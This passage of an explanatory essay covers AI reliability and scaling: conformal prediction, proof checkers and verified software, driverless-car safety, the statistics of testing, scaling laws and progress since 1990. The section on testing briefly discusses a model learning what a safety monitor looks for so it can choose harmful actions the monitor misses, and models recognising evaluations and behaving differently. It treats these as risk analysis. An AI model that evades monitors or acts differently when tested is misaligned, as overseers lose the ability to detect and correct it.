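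They then sort the scores from lowest to highest and call the 950th one *q*. For a new message, the filter outputs every label that it gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If *q* is 0.8, a message with a 97% probability of being spam gets only the label "spam". A message with a 60% probability gets both labels, so a person decides which is right.

With *n* labelled messages and an acceptable miss rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

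P(right label is in the output) ≥ 1 − α

The proof is short. If the new message comes from the same distribution as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It lands in one of the first 950, and so is no higher than *q*, 95% of the time. The argument doesn't depend on how the filter works, so it holds for a huge neural network as well as for a simple formula. A bad filter still meets the guarantee, but it has to output both labels more often.

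The 95% is an average over all messages, so the filter can be wrong more than 5% of the time on some of them. If it outputs both labels for 40% of mail, it can't be wrong on those messages. All its errors then fall among the other 60%, where up to 8.3% of its decisions could be wrong. A filter can also meet the guarantee while doing very well on most people's mail and badly on one group's.

Distribution shift removes the guarantee, because a new kind of message is no longer equally likely to land in every place. Suppose the filter's output includes the right label for only 60% of the scams with their text inside a picture. Overall coverage then falls from 95% to about 93% if these scams make up 5% of mail, and to 77.5% if they make up half. The filter's output looks the same as before, so its owners won't notice unless they label some recent mail. They can then recalculate *q* from the new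 labels, which restores the guarantee until the mail changes again.

### Proof checkers and verified software

Using a verifier can work better than taking a vote, because only one of the model's answers has to be right. How well it works depends on how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer. Suppose a model writes a correct program 1% of the time, and a test suite passes every correct program and 1% of incorrect ones. About half of the programs that pass will be wrong. More attempts won't help, since each program that passes still has about an even chance of being wrong.

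Proof checkers almost eliminate such false acceptances. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check them. To prove that the sum of two even numbers, 2*m* and 2*n*, is even, the writer must supply a number that gives the sum when doubled. If a model proposes *m* + *n*, Lean uses the rules of arithmetic to confirm that 2(*m* + *n*) = 2*m* + 2*n*. If it proposes *m* × *n*, Lean rejects the proof. A small program called the kernel checks every step.

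For this reason, Kleppmann thinks writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models (*Prediction*, 2025). "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense," he writes, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes Claude's computer-checked proof of the theorem, which has 13 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read.

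The same method works on software, because "this program never crashes" is a mathematical statement about the program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on security proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Such proofs used to require a lot of expert labour. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

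The project started with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see if any crash it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically turned these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, far too many to test. The proofs run to about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library.

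EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries. Other ways of using the same libraries may therefore still be unsafe. The proofs also concern a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V processors, while most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, Leip (2026) announced a proof for a complete x86 program in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, and believes it is the first published.

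### What a checked proof can miss

A proof checker confirms that a program meets its specification, but it doesn't check whether the specification is what anyone wanted. A library that always returned an empty file would pass a proof that it never crashes, but it would be useless. Similarly, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that deletes the whole list meets it, because an empty list is in order.

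Experts often make such mistakes. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Sosso, Arora and Spitters used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems that ask for a program and a Lean proof that it is correct. They found that 80 of the human-written reference specifications were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted all of these findings. Where the specifications were sound, the best set-up succeeded from start to finish on 96.2% of problems. In the original evaluation, no system had solved more than one of the 161. At least for small programs like these, writing the proof is therefore now easier than writing a correct specification.

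In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) see the same change in commercial work. They describe how the head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise some of Anthropic's software, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct, because the model also chose what to prove and which assumptions to make.

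Formal verification still rests on assumptions, even when experts choose them. A review of one Lean project from the Ethereum Foundation lists several, including that Lean's kernel is correct and that the researchers accurately translated the official description of the processor. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that, over a decade of work on cryptographic software, bugs repeatedly turned up in unverified parts, such as the code that connects a library to other programs, while large verified parts stayed free of them. This is a good record for verification, but users depend on the unverified parts too. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but finds little reassurance in the label "formally verified", because people use it for many different things.

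Most everyday work has no formal specification. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a diagnosis sensible or a letter tactful. A second language model can review such work, but it may share the first one's errors, so its approval is more like another vote than a proof. Proof checkers therefore fully answer the sceptic's objection about reliability for some tasks, especially in mathematics and parts of software, but barely address it for others.

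### Driverless cars

Driving has no proof checker either, and a car can't try a junction five times and keep the best attempt. Driving is a useful test of the engineering approach because mistakes cause physical harm and the results can be compared with human drivers' records. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, reported that its cars had driven 96 million miles without a human at the wheel by June 2025. The cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 80% fewer with any injury, than Waymo estimated for human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

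Waymo made this comparison itself, and the human figures include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The difference is still large, and Waymo's cars rely heavily on neural networks.

It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the networks. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so if one sensor misses an object, another may still detect it. Because these sensors work on different physical principles, they are less likely to make the same errors than three cameras would be. The cars also carry detailed maps prepared in advance, operate only in areas the company has chosen, and can ask remote staff for advice in confusing situations. Every Waymo car has all of these aids, so their effects can't be separated using the crash figures.

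Remote help can become a weakness shared by the whole fleet. When a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at once that replies were slow, and some cars stood still in the road. In the same month, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. Unlike one human driver's carelessness, a fault in shared software affects every car in the fleet, though a single update can also correct them all.

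Driverless cars are a serious counterexample to the sceptic's claim that a network must be free of strange errors before it can do dangerous work. But they have extra sensors, a restricted driving area and people to call for help, so they are weaker evidence about systems without these safeguards.

### How much testing can prove

Serious crashes are common enough to count over 96 million miles, but deaths are much rarer. To see how much driving it would take to learn about them, suppose that a system fails with probability *r* on each trial and that trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Values of *r* that make this chance less than 5% are implausible after a clean record. Setting it equal to 5% gives

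r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system passes *n* trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This limit is 1% after 300 clean trials and one in a million after 3 million. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than this, a fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death. Showing that the rate was ten times lower would take about 2.5 billion miles without a death. After each major software update, it is also unclear how much of the old record still applies.

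The rule also requires the trials to resemble real use, so a million miles on quiet motorways are little evidence of how a car will perform on city streets. Someone must also recognise each failure, which is easy for a car crash but not for a subtle flaw in a program.

Engineers can often avoid running millions of trials by testing safeguards separately. Suppose a disaster requires a model to take a harmful action and a monitor to miss it, each with a probability of one in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, they occur together only once in a million trials. Roughly 3,000 trials of each part without a failure would support the two separate figures, whereas testing the whole system would take 3 million. This method works only if the failures are independent, and a model that had learned what the monitor looks for might choose harmful actions that the monitor would miss.

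These difficulties are greatest for catastrophic behaviour by advanced AI models, because nobody can let it happen even a few times to measure its rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It had to rely on indirect evidence, such as experience with earlier models, tests of what models can do covertly, and monitoring of their use inside the company. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its trials no longer resemble real use, as 3/*n* assumes they do.

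METR reviewed this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it were higher. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says Anthropic removed nothing and no conclusions changed. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about a different risk, from models that automate AI research.

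Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe however it behaves in tests, but this reason will weaken as models become more capable.

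## The case that scale keeps improving performance

Models have quickly become more capable, and supporters of the scale claim expect this to continue. Their main evidence is a set of curves that relate a language model's loss to its size, training data and training computation. The curves have held over a very wide range of sizes. But loss measures how well a model predicts text, so supporters need further evidence that a lower loss leads to better work.

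### The scaling law, term by term

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found the first broad evidence in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks on translation, text, images and speech, and in each case the error fell along a similar curve as the training data grew. Better network designs lowered the curve but barely changed its steepness. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found similar curves for model size and computation as well as data.

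For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted the formula that people now usually mean by "the scaling law":

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *L* is the average loss per token, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss from limited training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies the fitted equation to two DeepMind models that took about the same computation to train.

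| Model | Weights | Training tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues recommended spending most extra computation on larger models. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" later showed that training data should grow as fast as model size, and that the language model Gopher was too big for the data it was trained on.

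*E* is never zero because text is partly unpredictable, like the café orders. If a sentence can continue equally well with "tea" or "coffee", even the best possible model has a loss of 0.69 on that word. In the version of the law that Majumdar derived, only the larger of the other two terms affects the loss, so increasing a resource that is already plentiful barely lowers it.

But a model that reached *E* would assign the exact probability to every possible next word and could still get every sum right, so *E* is not a minimum rate of wrong answers.

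### The arithmetic of a small exponent

The curves fall slowly. In the 2020 study, loss was roughly proportional to computation to the power −0.05, with no term for *E*. If the reducible part of the loss (everything above *E*) falls at that rate, ten times the computation cuts it by 11% (10^(−0.05) is about 0.89), and halving it takes about a million times the computation (2^20). According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion by the OpenAI team behind that model, OpenAI's convention was that each whole number in the GPT series meant about 100 times more computation. At this exponent, one such step cuts the reducible loss by 21%.

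The 2022 fit predicts a steeper fall, but only in the reducible part of the loss. With the best split of computation between model size and data, its exponents combine to about 0.15, so ten times the computation cuts the reducible loss by 30%, and halving that loss takes about 90 times the computation. Chinchilla's reducible loss was only about 0.25, so a 30% cut would lower its total loss by less than 4%.

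### How small falls in loss become large gains

Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 0.06 lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% to Gopher's 60% on MMLU, a set of exam questions covering 57 subjects.

A small drop in loss can hide a large gain in ability, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a text depend on following an argument, and a model goes from giving the right token a 10% probability to giving it 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls by ln 9, or 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.022. That drop would be barely noticeable on the loss curve, even though users would find that the model could suddenly follow arguments. Sinha and colleagues showed that small gains per step matter even more over long tasks.

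The link between loss and benchmark scores is fairly loose, however, because loss depends only on the probability of the right token. If a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%, it will choose that answer when the others have 20% each, but not when one of them has 50%, even though the loss is the same in both cases. Arachne Mag reports that accuracy on most benchmarks follows an S-shaped curve as computation grows exponentially, hardly changing at first, then climbing quickly and levelling off near the top. A sudden jump on one benchmark is therefore compatible with a smooth loss curve.

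A smooth average can also hide uneven progress. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 transformers with matched amounts of computation to see how performance gaps between different kinds of test text changed with scale. They argue that ordinary scaling laws show clean trends because they average over groups of cases that can improve at quite different rates. This matters for reliability because a user may depend on a group that improves more slowly.

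### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for expecting this simple recipe to win. In the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Then a general method that could use more computation, usually search or learning, outperformed those programs.

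In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, applies much the same idea to current models. He writes that the many techniques built around these models mostly make use of intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

Sutton's lesson generalises from historical examples that he chose. Computer vision fits it imperfectly, because the convolutional networks that won in 2012 had some knowledge about images built into their design. The argument also doesn't single out language models, which Sutton has since criticised for imitating human text instead of learning from experience. The essay is more useful as a test for proposed replacements, because it suggests that a new method that can't use more computation will probably lose to one that can.

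### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The scaling law above is only about pretraining. Since 2024, developers have also put much more computation into two other things.

One method is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem 16 times and a program finds that two of the answers are right. Training then adjusts the weights to make the reasoning in those two attempts more likely and the reasoning in the other 14 less likely. Over many problems, the model learns useful habits that nobody programmed, such as checking its own results.

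Performance can also improve with more computation at answer time, when the model writes more reasoning before it answers or makes several attempts. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it reported that accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily as the computation used for either training or answering grew exponentially.

Neither shows up much in pretraining loss. The clearest example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) is a comparison of GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

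Overall progress sped up at about the same time. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before.

It isn't clear how long this boost can last. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. That looks like two companies adopting the same method at different times. In *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a commenter suggests that the extra speed came from reinforcement learning catching up with the scale of pretraining. If so, the boost may soon end, leaving the trend less than a year ahead of where it would have been. But nostalgebraist describes progress that has stayed faster since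 each change, rather than a single jump.

Answer-time computation raises a different worry, because users pay for it with every answer. If models can complete longer tasks only when users spend more and more on each one, the gains will be hard to sustain. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* rejects this as the main explanation for recent progress. A simple check is whether the cost of running agents doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete.

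### Whether the gains spread beyond checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR's November tests, which found weakness on open-ended tasks, fit this pattern. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability study, told MIT Technology Review that this weakness was no surprise.

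Checkable tasks don't all benefit equally either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a speed-up in four measures of progress and found one in all but WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. Scores on that test followed a single straight line throughout. A program can mark these tasks, so the lack of a checker doesn't explain the result. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions.

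*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) provides a harder test by comparing extrapolations from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, and real projects differ from benchmark tasks in many ways besides being harder to check. Even so, the gap is large enough that anyone who uses a benchmark trend to forecast everyday work will probably expect too much too soon.

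Gains from pretraining could spread to more tasks than gains from reinforcement learning, because predicting the next word doesn't require a separate way to check answers. A model can train on any text, including philosophy and tactful letters. For tasks that are hard to train with reinforcement learning, it therefore matters whether pretraining is still improving.

### How predictions about scaling have turned out

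Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding, and that a falling loss didn't amount to real understanding. The title was badly wrong as a forecast about capability, since models have gone on to master games with unfamiliar rules and prove major conjectures. Marcus also questioned whether models could be trusted, and hallucinations and strange errors have persisted through every increase in scale so far, although they have become less common.

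Other forecasters underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts put the chance at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

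Progress was also fast on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When it came out in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of it. The next month, OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for o3.

This record should make people wary of predicting that progress is about to stop. It is weaker evidence that scale keeps improving performance, because forecasters could have underestimated the gains from better methods as easily as those from bigger models. Reinforcement learning also does best on tests with answers that are easy to check, like FrontierMath.

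### The pretraining slowdown and its end

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than companies had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later spoke of a return to an "age of research", told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Outsiders couldn't check these claims at the time, because companies didn't publish their models' training losses.

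Two years later, OpenAI published its record. Pachocki reported log-perplexity, another name for the average loss per token. OpenAI measured it on a part of its private code that the models hadn't seen in training.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models began producing major mathematical results at around 0.76. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. Over 100 tokens of code, that difference makes the right text about three million (e^15) times as probable.

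The 2024 reports about OpenAI's pretraining turned out to be right. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Except for the much larger GPT-4.5, nearly all the progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. These methods kept capability rising, so people who inferred that AI was stalling were wrong. Pretraining was not finished either, since loss started falling again with GPT-5.3.

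*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to METR's copy of the data, which covers 13 models. Until early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

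### Why computation alone would not predict this

If computation grows by the same factor every year, a scaling law predicts that loss will fall by less each year, because each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss. The curve should therefore flatten, but OpenAI's became steeper.

For loss to fall seven times as fast through computation alone, computation would have to grow at least seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If a company's training runs had been growing fourfold a year, they would now have to grow about 16,000-fold (4^7) a year, which no company could afford for long.

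A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research and computing power all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. On this account, the loss curve will become less steep again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. This seems quite likely to be part of the explanation, but no one outside the company can say how large a part, because the published graph doesn't show how much computation each model took. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see those figures.

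Anthropic's figures suggest that better methods also matter a lot. According to Techkoll, its models' loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's and without a long flat period beforehand. Yet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is at most about 170 times Chinchilla's total in 2022. The same article describes an unreleased model from November with a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, so Anthropic's progress hasn't levelled off.

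These findings count against the crudest version of the scale claim, that bigger computers are enough. They fit quite well with a broader version, in which steadily refining the same basic approach lowers the loss and more computation adds to the benefit.

### Lower loss and capability

Some people doubt that the change in OpenAI's curve is real. Toby Ord suspects that it may result from the way OpenAI measured loss. The test set is small and consists of code, which developers have been emphasising more in training. OpenAI's newer models also divide text into tokens differently, which can change the loss per token. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some reassurance about the use of code. Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 publicly available reasoning models on code, web pages and other text. The losses on the different kinds of text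 were strongly correlated, and the choice of text made little difference to the conclusions.

A more serious problem is that nothing similar has happened to capability. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a change of pace in early 2026. Techkoll reports a hypothesis from three METR researchers that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. They suggest that this skill can improve while loss stays flat, and that the balance between the two may have shifted over time.

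Jared Kaplan led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which added a lot to Claude's capability while hardly changing the loss.

In Ivanov's data, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index among models whose base versions had the same loss. That is about half of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall, so lower loss would account for roughly the other half. Ivanov warns that this may not apply to the leading companies' private models. Either way, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls is no reason to expect a sevenfold change in anything a user would notice.

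### Data, power and money

Under the scaling law, a shortage of one resource limits the gains from adding another. If Chinchilla's training text had stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have had a loss of about 1.85, which is 1.69 plus a data term of 0.163. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text, and the supply of human-written text is limited.

One response to the shortage of text is to have models write more. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on how documents relate to one another, used it to generate a large set of new documents, and then trained on the old and new text together. This extracts more from the same sources and did better than repeating the original text, but it can't supply facts that the sources never contained, such as an obscure person's birthday. Reinforcement learning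 also avoids the shortage, because the model produces its own attempts and needs only problems and a way to check its answers.

Money and electricity are more immediate constraints. At a scaling exponent of 0.05, increasing the cost of a training run from $100 million to $100 billion would cut the reducible loss by only 29%. An Arachne Mag essay predicted that the largest cloud companies' investment would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026, which would make further building more dependent on outside investors. It also predicted that AI's demand for power would exceed the available capacity in the United States. Better training methods ease both constraints, as Anthropic's fairly modest training runs show, but companies cannot schedule the discovery of such methods as they schedule the construction of a data centre.

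### A fitted trend is not a law

These formulas, often called laws, are curves fitted to past results, and even their constants are uncertain. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data behind the 2022 formula and put *E* at 1.82 instead of 1.69. That shrinks the estimated room for improvement below Chinchilla's loss from about 0.25 to 0.16. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki also lists the unknown floor among the difficulties with using loss as a shared measure. They add that loss can completely fail to track ability. For example, a model that never wrote the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

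The formulas also apply only to text similar to what researchers fitted them to. Like a test score, loss on held-out data is an average over one distribution, so a smooth curve doesn't guarantee that a model will perform well in new conditions or on inputs chosen by an attacker.

Forecasts are sensitive to the assumed trend. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, a model series would reach 0.70 in under five months at the 2026 rate, but in almost three years at the earlier rate. A forecast made at the end of 2025 from the flatter trend would have been wrong within months, and one made now from the steeper trend could be just as wrong in the other direction.

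## What has changed since 1990

Better training methods seem to explain part of the recent fall in loss, which is some evidence against the claim that little has changed since about 1990 except scale and engineering.

The best-known statement of the claim is James Somers's article *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). Somers wrote that AI now amounts to deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, and that "deep learning is backprop". Hinton and two colleagues had described backprop, short for backpropagation, in a 1986 paper. Somers suggested that the field might be at the end of a revolution rather than the beginning, and that progress could level off if researchers had already got most of what they could out of this one idea. Hinton complained to him that most conferences consisted of "making minor variations". David Duvenaud compared the field to bridge-building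 before physics, when someone whose bridge fell down would add pillars, and pillars would become the fashion because the bridge then stayed up.

The article appeared in September 2017, three months after Google researchers introduced the transformer, but Somers didn't mention it. One of his candidates for the next big idea was Hinton's "capsules", an imitation of the columns of neurons in the brain, which had not yet improved networks much and never caught on. It is very hard to tell at the time which of many variations will prove major.

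### Who had which idea by 1991

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group worked on neural networks in Munich around 1990, places the foundations earlier still. His *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) traces the chain rule to Leibniz in 1676, the first working deep networks to Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in 1965, and backpropagation to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970. He compares progress since 2000 to the 20th century's improvements to 19th-century cars.

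In *Deep Learning: Our Miraculous Year 1990–1991*, Schmidhuber credits his own group with several ideas that many people consider recent. They include pretraining, distillation (training one network to imitate another), networks that learn by competing with each other, and an early form of the transformer.

Some of this credit is in dispute. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* agrees that Hinton and colleagues didn't discover backpropagation, but credits their 1986 paper with making it popular. Schmidhuber also rejects the description of one of his earlier methods in the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which learn by competing. He accepts that writing a history that features his own team so prominently may look like a conflict of interest. The continuity claim doesn't depend much on who deserves the credit. If Schmidhuber is right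 about the dates, even more of today's ingredients are over 30 years old.

The early transformer shows how much can depend on details, though. Both versions give each earlier token *i* a relevance score *sᵢ* and use the scores to combine information *vᵢ* from those tokens:

1991: output = Σ sᵢvᵢ

2017: output = Σ e^(sᵢ)vᵢ / Σ e^(sᵢ)

Suppose one earlier token has a score of 8 and 1,000 irrelevant ones have a score of 1. The 1991 formula gives the relevant token 8 parts in 1,008, or less than 1% of the total weight, while the 2017 formula gives it 52%. This makes it much easier for the newer version to pick out one useful word from a long text. But the newer version compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation. The 1991 version updates a running total, so its computation only doubles. Schmidhuber says no journal would have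 accepted a network that needed the extra computation in 1991, when computing was about a million times more expensive.

A description such as "a network that weighs earlier inputs by relevance" fits both the 1991 formula and the 2017 formula that made current language models possible, so by that description the idea dates from 1991.

### The 1989 digit reader, rebuilt

LeCun's 1989 network is a more direct comparison. It read handwritten digits from American postcodes in 16-by-16-pixel greyscale images. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images in three days on a workstation. It misread 5.0% of about 2,000 new images.

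The machine-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022. The original pictures seem to be lost, so he shrank pictures from MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out. His copy trained in 90 seconds on a laptop and got 4.1% of the test pictures wrong. He then updated it one change at a time, keeping the earlier changes.

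| Version | Error on training pictures | Error on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 0.14% | 5.00% |
| Reproduction | 0.62% | 4.09% |
| Modern loss for choosing between classes | 0% | 4.38% |
| Modern form of gradient descent | 0% | 3.59% |
| Training pictures shifted by up to a pixel | 1.70% | 2.19% |
| Dropout and a simpler type of unit | 1.47% | 1.59% |
| Reproduction with about seven times the data, no other changes | 2.03% | 2.74% |
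| All the changes and about seven times the data | 1.07% | 1.25% |

The modern loss only helped the network memorise its training pictures. Most of the improvement came from the shifts and dropout, which both make memorisation harder. Shifting a picture turns it into a slightly different example, while dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend too much on any of them.

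These techniques cut the error by 61% with no extra data, while the extra data alone cut it by 33%. The techniques would also have run on 1989 hardware, though training would have taken almost 12 days instead of three. On this small task, better ideas helped more than a larger dataset, which is not what the continuity claim would suggest. The smallest differences in the table mean little, since the gap between 1.59% and 1.25% is about seven misclassified pictures. Even the gap between the original and the reproduction could be chance.

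Karpathy's view was closer to Somers's. He wrote that "not much has changed in 33 years on the macro level", because researchers still train layers of artificial neurons with backpropagation and gradient descent. The main difference he saw was size. By 2022, large image networks had a few billion weights and learned from around 100 million times as much pixel data. After the changes in the table, he had run out of easy improvements. Several later inventions help mostly in much bigger networks, and a tiny transformer did worse than the old convolutional design. To go further, he would have needed a bigger network and therefore a faster computer.

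He did describe one large change in how people use networks. Training a new network from scratch for each task, as LeCun did for digits, was becoming outdated. Developers increasingly started with a big pretrained model and either adapted it or gave it instructions.

### 1990 and 2026 side by side

The following table compares the digit reader with a leading language model of 2026.

| Component | Digit reader, about 1990 | Language model, 2026 |
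|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Backpropagation and a form of gradient descent | Backpropagation and a form of gradient descent |
| Architecture | Small convolutional network | Transformer with billions of weights or more |
| Objective | Make the output close to the right digit | Predict the next token, then earn rewards for good answers |
| Data | 7,291 labelled pictures | Trillions of tokens of text, plus the model's own attempts at problems |
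| Training signal | A person's label for each picture | The text itself, human preferences and automatic checks |
| Tools and computation at answer time | One pass through the network, no tools | Long reasoning, web search, running and correcting code |

Somers's description fits the first row almost perfectly, but fits the later rows less and less well. Some of the entries on the right already existed in laboratories around 1990. For example, Schmidhuber's 1991 pretraining method had a network predict the next input in a stream, and he was also working on reinforcement learning. But nobody had combined all these parts in one system large enough for them to be useful.

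The change in the last row has probably improved reliability the most. The digit reader had one chance at each picture, whereas an agent that runs its own program can detect a failure and try again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR's tasks could measure.

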